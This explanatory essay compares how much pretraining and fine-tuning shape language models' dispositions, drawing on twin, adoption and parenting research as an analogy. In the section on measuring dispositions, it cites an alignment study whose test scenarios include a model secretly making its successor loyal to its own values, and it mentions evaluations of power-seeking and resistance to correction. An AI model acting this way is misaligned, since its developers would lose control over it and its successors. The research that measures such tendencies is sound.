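# How Much Fine-Tuning Shapes a Language Model's Dispositions Compared with Pretraining

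## The stages of training and what "how much" can mean

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network. Training changes these numbers gradually until the model scores better on some measure. Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, uses a vast corpus of general text. The later stages use far less data and have a narrower aim, usually to produce an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. How much each stage contributes to the finished model's character matters to anyone who builds, regulates or relies on such models, because it affects where a correction would do most good and how easily it might be undone.

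### From corpus to assistant

In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for a text drawn from the corpus D, and the sum adds up the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula mentions honesty or helpfulness. A swindler's letter and a nurse's notes count alike, and predicting either one well requires some grasp of the sort of person who writes that way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* puts this at the centre of its account: a good enough predictor of text has to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it, which the company calls personas.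 According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics and code. A model that has been through only pretraining and midtraining is a base model. Midtraining can overlap with the assistant stage that follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully documented open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so some of the assistant training happens before the assistant stage begins.

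Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the replies. They use the same log-probability measure as before, but count only the tokens of the reply, given the user's request. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has, more than adding new ones. This description covers only abilities and leaves open whether character works the same way.

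Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with a judgement about which answer in each pair is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these judgements and use its score as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

Reinforcement learning differs from all the prediction stages in one respect that matters later on. The model writes its own answers, each answer x receives a number R(x), and training maximises the expected reward over those answers:

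$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

In reinforcement learning, the reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training can reward only behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally, so the results depend on the earlier stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's midtraining, which included a lot of reasoning and had already given the models a habit of correcting themselves.

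Fine-tuning is a broader term than any of these. It means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whether by the developer or by someone who downloads the model.

### How large the stages are

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built models of 6.9 billion weights to study this subject. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens and midtraining another 50 billion. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and DPO used 270,000 preference pairs. They did no reinforcement learning. Pretraining and midtraining together therefore used nearly 140 tokens for every token of supervised fine-tuning.

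Post-training looks tiny when measured in tokens, but less so when measured in time or computation. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training, some of it spent on repeated trial runs. They then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds roughly 4,700 chip-days, compared with some 40,700 for the pretraining run. In February 2026, the software company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its coding model took more computation than pretraining the underlying base model.

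So "far less data" need not mean "far less training", and the balance is shifting toward post-training. Anthropic notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and expects the growth to continue. Results from a model with light supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to one that also had months of reinforcement learning. Neither tokens nor chip-days measure how much a stage changes a model's dispositions. A short stage could in principle change them a great deal, and a long one could mostly teach skills such as algebra.

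### What a disposition is

A disposition, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Researchers measure it as a rate. A single answer is very little evidence of a disposition, because the same model can answer differently when the same question is repeated, when it is reworded, or when its options are reordered.

Tice and colleagues dealt with this by asking every question in eight formats, using four layouts with both orders of the answers. To create the questions, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 texts about AI safety and had it write 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model being tested is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. They reported how often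 the tested model picked the misaligned action. The procedure also works on base models, provided that the prompt casts the model as an AI assistant. This condition is necessary because a base model can write as many different characters, and its rate of misaligned choices depends on which one it is asked to play. Tice and colleagues call the rate for the assistant character the alignment prior.

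Capability is something else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that could explain how to develop a bioweapon and refrains from doing so: it has the capability without the propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the distinction into mathematics. More of a capability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Offer a model $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be perfectly able to multiply. Their formula for the chance of success is

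$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency (no longer the weights), b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the tendency helps with the task, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the standard curve for a capability. The team's estimates of tendencies from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is some evidence that the tendencies are stable. The work covered only four tendencies, including risk aversion and introversion, but *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since supplied materials for studying more.

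How well any of these rates predict real behaviour is less certain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that choosing between two described actions has little in common with working as an agent, a model connected to tools, which might have to piece together from emails and chat messages that it has an opportunity to misbehave. They doubt that such choices predict how agents behave, but treat this as an open empirical question. Better measurements are slow to arrive. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for one propensity, a form of dishonesty, and leaves out its preliminary results on power-seeking and resistance to correction. Multiple-choice rates are good enough for comparing two models on the same test, which is how most research on training stages uses them, but they deserve much less confidence as predictions of what an agent will do with a company's files.

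### The comparison with parenting

One proposed analogy is that fine-tuning is to pretraining as parenting is to heredity and peers. Pretraining would supply both the inborn temperament and the people a child grows up among, and fine-tuning would be the deliberate upbringing, short by comparison and aimed at good conduct. Twin and adoption studies have found that growing up in the same home makes siblings only slightly more alike, so if the analogy holds, developers should expect fine-tuning to explain rather little of how models differ. Other writers divide nature from nurture differently. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* counts all the training data and the training procedure as nurture, and only the transistors, the network's design and the basic method for adjusting weights as nature. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude also sets Claude's "nature" beside its training process without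 dividing that process into stages. Under either of those versions, finding that nurture matters most would not show which stage of training was responsible. The parenting analogy at least draws its line within training, which developers can change.

### Share, reach and persistence

The question "How much does fine-tuning matter?" can be about share, reach or persistence. *Share* is the fraction of the differences between models in a group that is associated with differences in their fine-tuning. *Reach* is how far a developer could move a disposition by changing only the fine-tuning. *Persistence* is whether a changed disposition stays changed when someone trains the model on something else.

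A hypothetical case shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose we fine-tune two base models and measure how often each then agrees with a user who has just said something false. There are three fine-tuning datasets. Two are similar, ordinary assistant datasets written by different companies, and the third, written by a researcher, is full of flattery.

| | Ordinary dataset 1 | Ordinary dataset 2 | Flattering dataset |
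|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 10% | 12% | 70% |
| Base model B | 30% | 32% | 90% |

If only the ordinary datasets are used, the four rates are 10, 12, 30 and 32 per cent. The choice of base model then accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, and fine-tuning for 1 per cent. But replacing the first ordinary dataset with the flattering one raises base model A's rate from 10 to 70 per cent, a reach of 60 points. If both versions of A are then trained further on harmless questions about cookery, the flattering version drops to 16 per cent and the ordinary one stays at 10, so a tenth of the gap survives.

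The share is the easiest of the three to misread, because it depends on the group of models as much as on the stage. If the flattering dataset is included in the group, fine-tuning's share rises from 1 per cent to 89 per cent, although no entry in the table has changed. Real figures have the same problem. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five commercial models on how well their answers fitted a set of values, giving each model five different instructions about what character to adopt, from utilitarian to Taoist. The instruction accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the scores and the model for 21 per cent. Five blander characters would probably have given the models a larger share. Shares also make sense only if the effects of the stages can be added together, as they can in the table. When a recipe works on Qwen and fails on Llama, part of the result comes from the combination of recipe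 and model, and cannot properly be assigned to either stage.

Each question needs a different test. To measure shares, researchers use cross-tuning. They train each of several base models on each of several datasets, fill in a table like the one above, and check whether the results vary more by row or by column. To measure reach, they change one stage and hold the others fixed. This gives only a lower bound on what the stage can do, since a small effect may just mean that the intervention was weak. To measure persistence, they train the model further and measure again, and the result applies only to that kind and amount of further training. Anthropic did this when it trained Claude on documents about its constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. Alignment improved, and the improvement lasted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

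A single experiment can answer two of these at once. Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in their base models' pretraining data, then gave all the models identical post-training. Their measurements before post-training show the reach of the pretraining data, and those taken afterwards show its persistence. Persistence always matters for pretraining, because nearly everyone uses a model only after post-training, but it matters for fine-tuning only if somebody trains the model again.

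The difference in cost also skews the evidence. Each base model in that experiment took about 20,000 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the team could not afford to repeat runs with different random starting points to measure how much the results vary by chance. Supervised fine-tuning on less than one per cent as many tokens is correspondingly cheaper, so researchers can test dozens of variations and use much larger models.

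## How twin studies divide up influence, and what they found about parenting

Psychologists cannot experiment on upbringing as freely as developers can on model training, because they cannot assign babies to parents at random or raise the same child twice. Instead, they take pairs of people who share their genes or their home to a known degree and compare how alike the pairs turn out. Twins are the most useful such pairs. In the terms introduced above, a twin study measures share: how much of the difference between people in a population is associated with their genes, and how much with the homes they grew up in.

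### The arithmetic

Identical twins grow from a single fertilised egg and have the same genes. Fraternal twins grow from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together with the same parents. A researcher might give a sociability questionnaire to several hundred pairs of each kind, then calculate the correlation between twins' scores for each kind, called rMZ for identical (monozygotic) pairs and rDZ for fraternal (dizygotic) pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's score predicts the other's exactly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it.

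The standard model divides the differences between people into three parts. Heritability, h², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², is whatever makes children raised in the same home more alike, beyond their genes. The nonshared environment, e², is whatever makes such children differ, beyond their genes, and it includes chance and measurement error. Identical twins have all their genes and their home in common, while fraternal twins have half their genes and their home in common:

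$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2 \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}) \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ} \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

Suppose the sociability scores correlate at 0.50 for identical pairs and 0.27 for fraternal pairs. Heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations, or 46 per cent. The shared environment accounts for twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical correlation, or 4 per cent, and the nonshared environment accounts for the remaining 50 per cent.

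The shared-environment estimate is sensitive to error because the formula doubles the fraternal correlation, along with any error in it. If that correlation had been 0.30, the estimate would have been 10 per cent. With 500 pairs of each kind, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so one study of that size is hardly enough to distinguish a modest effect of the home from none.

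### What the method assumes

The most disputed assumption, called the equal environments assumption, is that none of identical twins' extra similarity comes from being treated more alike. *Contemporary Research on Parenting* (Collins, Maccoby and colleagues, 2000) points out that parents do treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If that treatment raises the correlation between identical twins by d, the formulas overstate heritability by 2d and understate the shared environment by d. A d of just 0.05 would turn a true heritability of 36 per cent and shared environment of 9 per cent into the 46 and 4 per cent of the example. One answer is that parents are mostly reacting to children who already behave alike, so the similar treatment is an effect of the genes. That seems right when parents respond to two babies who both smile a lot, but less so when they dress twins alike.

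The model also assumes that people do not pick partners who resemble them on the trait being studied. When people do, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. The formulas are then biased in the other direction, underestimating heritability and overestimating the influence of the shared environment.

The formula also requires genetic effects to add up, gene by gene, but some traits may depend on particular combinations of genes. Identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few, so rMZ can exceed twice rDZ. The formula then gives a negative value for shared environment, which is impossible for a proportion. Researchers who get this result usually replace shared environment in the model with non-additive genetic effects, because two correlations don't contain enough information to estimate both.

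### Fifty years of results

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. The 2,748 publications covered 17,804 traits, from eye conditions to religious belief. They reported a total of 14,558,903 twin pairs, but one study often reports on several traits, so many pairs were counted more than once. Correcting for this leaves about 2.2 million pairs. A third of the studies used American twins, and less than 1 per cent came from Africa and South America combined.

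The studies' estimates averaged 49 per cent for heritability and 17 per cent for the shared environment, but the pooled correlations were 0.64 for identical pairs and 0.34 for fraternal pairs, which give about 60 and 4 per cent under the formulas. Polderman and colleagues trace the discrepancy to researchers dropping the shared environment whenever its estimate is negative. If the formula gives 20 per cent for one trait and −10 per cent for another, the average is 5, but researchers would report 20 and 0, which average 10. That is too high if the negative result was a fluke, but if it came from non-additive genes, the zero may be correct and 5 is too low. The right shared-environment figure for all traits together is therefore probably between 4 and 17 per cent.

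The result is clearer for temperament and personality. The pooled correlations were 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins, which puts heritability at 48 per cent and the effect of the shared environment close to zero.

Polderman and colleagues also report that 69 per cent of traits, and 84 per cent for personality, fit a model in which twins resemble each other only through additive genes, so that rMZ is exactly twice rDZ. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer (2015) notes in *The Heritability of Everything* that a result counts as fitting whenever the data cannot rule the model out, and small studies can rule out very little. With only 20 pairs, an rMZ of 0.7 and an rDZ of 0.2 would count as fitting. Pooling the studies does not test the equal environments assumption either, because every study relies on it.

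### Where the home does matter

Children from the same home do grow alike on some traits, but the overall average doesn't show this. The table below applies the formulas to some of the pooled correlations that Polderman and colleagues report.

| Trait | Identical pairs | Fraternal pairs | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 48% | −1% |
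| Depressive episodes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 40% | 5% |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 50% | 16% |
| Higher-level cognition | 0.71 | 0.44 | 54% | 17% |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 74% | 17% |
| Alcohol disorders | 0.63 | 0.41 | 44% | 19% |
| Tobacco disorders | 0.72 | 0.47 | 50% | 22% |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 16% | 33% |

The figure for social values rests on few studies and could easily be off by a dozen points, but the studies' own estimates for that group also averaged 27 per cent. Polderman and colleagues report that the correlations for religion, education and conduct disorders suggest an influence from the shared environment. Upbringing seems to have more effect on what people believe and whether they get into trouble than on whether they are outgoing or anxious.

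The figures in the last column reflect more than parenting. Tall people tend to marry tall people, and that departure from random mating could account for much of the 17 per cent for height. The shared environment also includes the twins' neighbourhood, school and shared friends, so some of the 22 per cent for tobacco may come from friends who smoke.

Across all traits, Polderman and colleagues found that both identical and fraternal twins become less alike after adolescence, and that estimates of heritability and of the shared environment both fall. For measured intelligence, however, heritability rises with age, while the shared environment accounts for a sizeable part of the differences among young children but little among adults. Part of the home's effect on intelligence therefore fades by adulthood. A common explanation is that older children choose more of their own books, friends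 and pastimes, and that their genes influence what they choose.

### Adoptive families and separated twins

Other designs use adoption to separate the effects of genes and homes without comparing identical and fraternal twins. Adoptive siblings share a home but are no more genetically similar than strangers, so the correlation between them directly estimates the effect of the shared environment. Identical twins separated early by adoption share all their genes but not a home, so their correlation directly estimates heritability. These estimates can be wrong if agencies place related children in similar homes, or if separated twins later spend time together.

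The best-known study of separated twins took place in Minnesota. Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017), in *Heritability of Personality*, report its average correlations as 0.52 for 44 identical pairs raised apart and 0.59 for 217 raised together. Growing up together thus added 0.07, well within the margin of error for so few separated pairs. When Bratko and colleagues pooled this study with a British and a Swedish one, the correlations were 0.45 apart and 0.47 together. However, the correlations for twins raised apart varied widely across the three studies, from 0.28 to 0.56.

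Adoption can also show what happens to the same family's children in very different homes. Collins and colleagues describe a French study of 20 children born to poor parents, abandoned in infancy, and adopted by upper-middle-class couples. All had siblings or half-siblings who had stayed with the mother. In middle childhood the adopted children's IQs averaged 14 points higher than those of their siblings, who were four times as likely to fail at school. The study measures how much a large change of home can affect children. Its results are compatible with the home accounting for a small share of the differences in an ordinary sample, since few children in such a sample experience so large a change. The children were also at an age when the home still has much of its effect on test scores.

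Twin studies give higher estimates of the heritability of personality than family and adoption studies do. Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, combined 62 independent results from more than 100,000 people and found an average heritability of 40 per cent. Twin studies alone gave 47 per cent, while family and adoption studies gave 22 per cent. Bratko and colleagues also found that children's personality scores correlated at 0.14 with their mothers' and 0.13 with their fathers'. Parents and children share half their genes, so doubling these correlations gives a heritability of 26 to 28 per cent, again below the twin estimate.

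Bratko and colleagues favour non-additive genetic effects as the explanation. Parents pass on single genes but not whole combinations of them, so comparing parents with children misses any effect of the combinations. Comparing identical twins captures that effect in full because they share all their genes. In the team's pooled data, the correlation between fraternal twins is 0.20, less than half that between identical twins, as this explanation predicts.

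The rival explanation is that identical twins are more alike because people treat them more alike than fraternal twins. If true heritability were 22 per cent, genes would account for 0.11 of the fraternal correlation, leaving 0.09 for the shared home. Genes and the shared home would then account for 0.31 of the identical correlation of 0.47, and the other 0.16 would have to come from treatment that only identical twins receive. But identical twins raised apart never had that common treatment, and they were nearly as alike as those raised together. This evidence is thin, but it favours the genetic explanation. Even under the rival explanation, the shared home would explain only about 9 per cent of the differences in personality.

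### Turkheimer's three laws

Well before these large reviews, Turkheimer had condensed the field's results into three laws, in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000):

1. All human behavioural traits are heritable.
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do.
3. Genes and families together leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behaviour unexplained.

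Each law corresponds to one of the three parts of the twin model. *The Fourth Law of Behavior Genetics* later drew on DNA studies to add that a typical trait involves very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

Turkheimer does not think the laws settle the nature–nurture debate in favor of nature. Genes look more orderly than environments partly because twins give researchers a ready way to measure genetic effects. No one has found pairs of people who had exactly the same experiences to compare with pairs who shared exactly half of them. With such pairs, researchers could measure the total effect of experience as precisely as they measure that of genes, and would know just as little about how it worked.

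The third law has proved the hardest to explain. In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed that siblings differ because of identifiable differences in their experiences, such as harsher discipline or different friends. Turkheimer cites a review of 43 studies that measured such differences. The nonshared environment accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour, but the measured differences typically explained less than 2 per cent. Turkheimer concludes that most of the rest comes from accidents and small events that have no consistent effect across people. Plomin and Daniels had considered this possibility and called it a "gloomy prospect", because it would leave researchers with little to study.

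### Harris and the case for peers

Judith Rich Harris co-wrote child development textbooks that treated parents as the main influence on a child, but she changed her mind in 1994. *Where Is the Child's Environment* (Harris, 1995) starts from behaviour-genetic estimates that genes account for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality, the shared home for 0 to 10 per cent, and measurement error for roughly 20 per cent. The shared home includes the parents' personalities, their ideas about discipline and the number of books in the house. If these had a consistent effect on personality, siblings would grow up more alike than they do.

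Parents could still influence personality by treating each child differently, and Harris tests this with birth order. First and later children have systematically different lives at home but do not differ systematically in their genes. In one set of surveys, two-thirds of American and British mothers admitted loving one child more, and at least 80 per cent of those preferred the younger. If treatment within the family shaped adult personality, this preference should have produced differences between older and younger siblings. But a study of 7,582 young adults and a survey of the world literature found no consistent effect of birth order on personality. Only children were not consistently different either.

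Harris therefore looks for influences outside the home. In her theory, children learn separately how to behave in each setting, and outside the home they learn it from groups of other children. She argues that they would become the same sort of adults if they kept their schools, neighbourhoods and friends but all the parents were switched around.

Harris's best evidence is about language. The children of immigrants speak their parents' language at home and their friends' language elsewhere, and switch between the two easily. In Hawaii, plantation workers from many countries had only a crude pidgin in common. Between 1900 and 1920 their children turned it into a complete new language, which they all spoke alike, whatever their parents' origins. English boys who were raised by nannies and left for boarding school at eight hardly knew their fathers, but they ended up with their fathers' accent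 and manners because the fathers had gone through the same schools. She also draws on the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers divided 11-year-old boys at a summer camp into two groups, and one group gave up swearing because the other group swore.

Nearly all of this concerns what children have in common with their group, whereas twin studies of personality concern how individuals differ. Peer groups don't easily explain those differences. Twins usually attend the same school and often know the same children, so if peer groups made their members alike in personality, they would make twins more alike too. That would show up as an effect of shared environment, which is close to zero for personality. Harris (2000), in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, responds that peers influence children in two ways. Children adopt the norms of their group, which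 makes them similar, but they also compete for status and settle into roles within it, which makes them different. She concedes that this second idea is "still largely untested", and in a later interview with Scientific American she called the theory incomplete. The analogy that treats pretraining as heredity and peers combined is therefore much better supported for heredity than for peers.

### The critics' reply

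Collins and colleagues, five developmental psychologists, answer Harris by arguing that teenagers resemble their friends mostly because they choose friends who are already like them. Peer influence tends to affect everyday behaviour and passing attitudes, and it changes when friendships change. Parents have a deeper and more lasting influence on religion, education and choice of occupation, and young adults often turn out more like their parents than they seemed as teenagers. Parents also affect which friends a child has. Harsh parenting contributes to aggression and trouble at school, and aggressive children who do badly at school become friends with one another, so behaviour that seems to come from a child's friends may have begun with the parenting.

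Their strongest evidence comes from experiments. Researchers gave nervous infant rhesus monkeys to calm foster mothers for the first six months. Nervous infants raised by nervous mothers were socially inept when they joined a larger group, but those raised by calm foster mothers rose to the top of its hierarchy. Mothering clearly mattered here, although the experiment does not establish how much ordinary differences between human parents have similar effects.

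Researchers can at least decide at random which parents receive training. In one trial, 153 recently divorced mothers of young sons took part in a parenting programme and another 85 did not. After a year the trained mothers were less coercive, and the more a mother's behaviour had improved, the more her son's had too, including at school. Collins and colleagues count this as evidence that the change in parenting caused the change in the boys. Harris objects that this evidence comes from comparing mothers who improved with mothers who did not, and these may differ in their genes as well as their parenting. Only comparing the two randomly chosen groups avoids that problem, and teachers who did not know which boys' mothers had been trained saw no difference between the two groups of boys.

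Harris had predicted this result. If children learn how to behave at home and at school separately, training parents should improve behaviour at home but not at school. She cites a summary by two researchers with long experience of such programmes, who reported that parents found the training effective at home but that studies had not shown any change at school.

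## What a small figure for the shared environment leaves open

The near-zero figure for personality measures how much more alike two children become because they grew up in the same home. People often take it to mean that parents do not matter, but a parent can change a child a good deal without making that child more like a brother or sister. The figure also depends on which homes a study includes.

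### Parenting that makes siblings differ

An event can count as nonshared because only one sibling goes through it, or because it makes siblings different, no matter who goes through it. The twin formulas use the second meaning. Plomin (2022), in *Nonshared environment*, gives the example of divorce, which happens to every child in the family but may affect each differently. Turkheimer argues that much of the nonshared half of human differences could come from siblings reacting differently to events, including those they experience together.

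A made-up case shows how the formulas treat parenting that affects children differently. Suppose that strict parents make half of all children more conscientious and provoke the other half into rebelling. We can measure both strictness and conscientiousness in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose one standard deviation more strictness raises conscientiousness by 0.4 standard deviations in the children who comply and lowers it by 0.2 in those who rebel. Strictness then accounts for 10 per cent of the differences in conscientiousness, the average of 0.4² and 0.2². Siblings grow more alike only through the average effect, 0.1, so the formulas attribute 0.1², or 1 per cent, to the shared environment. The other 9 per cent counts as nonshared environment if chance decides who rebels,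 and as heritability if genes do, because identical twins will then comply or rebel together.

Only some of parenting's effects can go undetected in this way. Nearly all parents want all their children to be happy and to stay out of prison, and someone who is patient with one child will probably handle the next one better than average too, so this skill would make siblings more alike. A small shared-environment figure is therefore evidence that, in ordinary homes, differences in general parental skill do not have large effects on personality.

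Identical twins whose parents treat them differently allow a more direct test, since neither genes nor the common home can explain any difference between them. In *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood*, Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025) studied 2,232 British twins from 1,116 families. When the twins were 5, and again at 10, interviewers asked each mother to talk about each child for five minutes. Raters scored the recordings for warmth and dissatisfaction, and the team combined the scores into one measure of affection. When the twins were 18, a different interviewer rated each one on the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, without knowing any of the earlier data.

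The table shows the difference in each trait, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more affection. The last column compares each twin only with their own identical twin, in about 574 pairs, and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Trait at 18 | Across all participants | Within identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.23 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) |
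| Agreeableness | 0.18 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.08) |

For openness and conscientiousness, the link across all participants shrinks by at least half when genes and home are the same. The remaining link is small but distinguishable from zero for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Twin studies would count this difference between identical twins as nonshared environment, even though it appears to come from the mother.

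Parenting of this kind still explains very little of the nonshared environment as a whole. Turkheimer noted that measured experiences explain little of the large nonshared environment, and later work has not changed that. Plomin cites an analysis of 4,000 pairs of twins whose parents reported on many aspects of their environments from preschool through adolescence. These reports predicted only 0.2 per cent of the nonshared differences in the behaviour problems that the twins reported at 21.

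Plomin suspects that much of the remainder is biological noise with no outside cause. He cites the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning and needs no care from its mother. Researchers raised genetically identical mollies in separate, identical tanks. The fish differed in swimming speed on their first day, and those differences predicted how fast they swam ten weeks later. Lasting individual differences can evidently arise without parents or peers. How much of human personality arises this way is unknown, but most of the nonshared half does not seem to come from parenting.

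### The range of homes in the sample

A twin study can detect the effects of differences between homes only if its sample contains those differences. Suppose homes account for 20 per cent of the variance in a trait across a country, but the families who volunteer for research have homes that vary only half as widely. Halving the spread cuts the variance due to homes to a quarter, from 20 units to 5, while the other 80 units stay the same. The shared environment then accounts for 5 of 85 units, or about 6 per cent, even though a given home affects a child exactly as before.

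Adoption lets researchers study larger changes in home environment. In *Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability*, Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues (2015) used Swedish national registers to find sets of full brothers in which the biological parents raised at least one and adoptive parents raised at least one other. They found 436 such sets with IQ scores from military conscription tests taken at ages 18 to 20. The adopted brothers scored 4.4 points higher on average than the brothers raised by their biological parents. In a separate sample of 2,341 sets of half-brothers, the difference was 3.2 points.

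The size of the gain depended on the difference in education between the two sets of parents. When the adoptive parents were better educated by at least two and a half steps on a five-point scale, the adopted brother scored 7.6 points higher than the one who stayed. When the biological parents were better educated by two steps or more, the adopted brother scored 3.8 points lower. That reversal would be surprising if agencies had simply picked the brighter boys for adoption. But after allowing for parental education, Kendler and colleagues still found the adopted brothers 3.4 points ahead, so something else about the adoptive homes, or about which boys were adopted, must account for most of the average gain.

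Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, studied outcomes closer to character than IQ, which is an ability. Their sample was 4,254 Swedish full siblings born to parents with a history of psychiatric illness, suicide attempts or crime. About 42 per cent of the biological parents had been convicted or suspected of a violent or property crime, against 5 per cent of the adoptive parents. The later conviction rate was 26 per cent for siblings who moved to adoptive homes before age 10 and 34 per cent for those who stayed. For psychiatric diagnoses, the figures were 30 and 36 per cent.

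The men among them were also interviewed by an army psychologist, who rated their emotional stability, leadership potential and fitness for service on a nine-point scale. Within families, adopted men scored 0.75 points higher, over a third of a standard deviation. That is a fairly large difference in something that resembles personality, and it lasted into adulthood. The main worry is that how difficult a child was may have affected whether the parents kept them. Liao and colleagues checked this by looking only at women who had a first child before 21 and gave that child up, probably because of their circumstances, and got similar results. Adoption also changes a child's school, neighbourhood and family income, so neither Swedish study isolates the effect of parenting. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since both used the same national registers and may include many of the same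 men.

Only one experiment has randomly assigned children to a family or an institution. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes how researchers drew the names of 136 abandoned children from a hat. The children were aged 6 to 31 months and lived in six institutions in Bucharest. Half went to foster families that the project recruited, trained and supported, and half received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institutions. The researchers tested the children repeatedly until they were 16 to 18.

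Across all ages, the foster-care group scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than the usual-care group on IQ and 0.28 higher on physical growth. Their symptoms of psychological disorder were 0.25 standard deviations lower, with the largest improvement in disorders of attachment, such as failing to seek comfort from a carer. These gaps stayed about the same size from the age of two and a half to the late teens. They probably understate the difference between a family and an institution, because the researchers kept comparing the original groups even after children had moved. By 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to families, and more than half of the foster-care group had left their first foster home.

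A few results from the trial concern dispositions more directly. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the fostered children were less irritable at 16. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that the two groups' average callousness scores at 12 did not clearly differ, but that children in usual care were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for concern. In a trial this small, that ratio may depend on a few children.

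Extreme deprivation could do great damage and still barely affect the results of a twin study. If one child in a thousand grew up in conditions that lowered IQ by 30 points, or two standard deviations, those conditions would account for about 0.4 per cent of the variance in IQ. The share would probably be even smaller in a sample of volunteers, which is likely to include hardly any of these children.

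### A share of the differences says nothing about the average

Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose across much of the world during the twentieth century, as children ate better and had fewer infections. South Korean women born in 1996 were roughly 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, an increase far too fast for genetic change to explain.

Both facts can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on the average. To calculate one, a researcher subtracts the group's average height from each person's height and checks whether twins differ from the average in the same direction. If a better diet added 10 centimetres to everyone, each person's distance from the average would stay the same, and so would the correlations for identical and fraternal twins and the heritability. A twin study of tall, well-fed people could therefore give the same results as one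 of their shorter, underfed great-grandparents, and neither study would show how much diet can change height.

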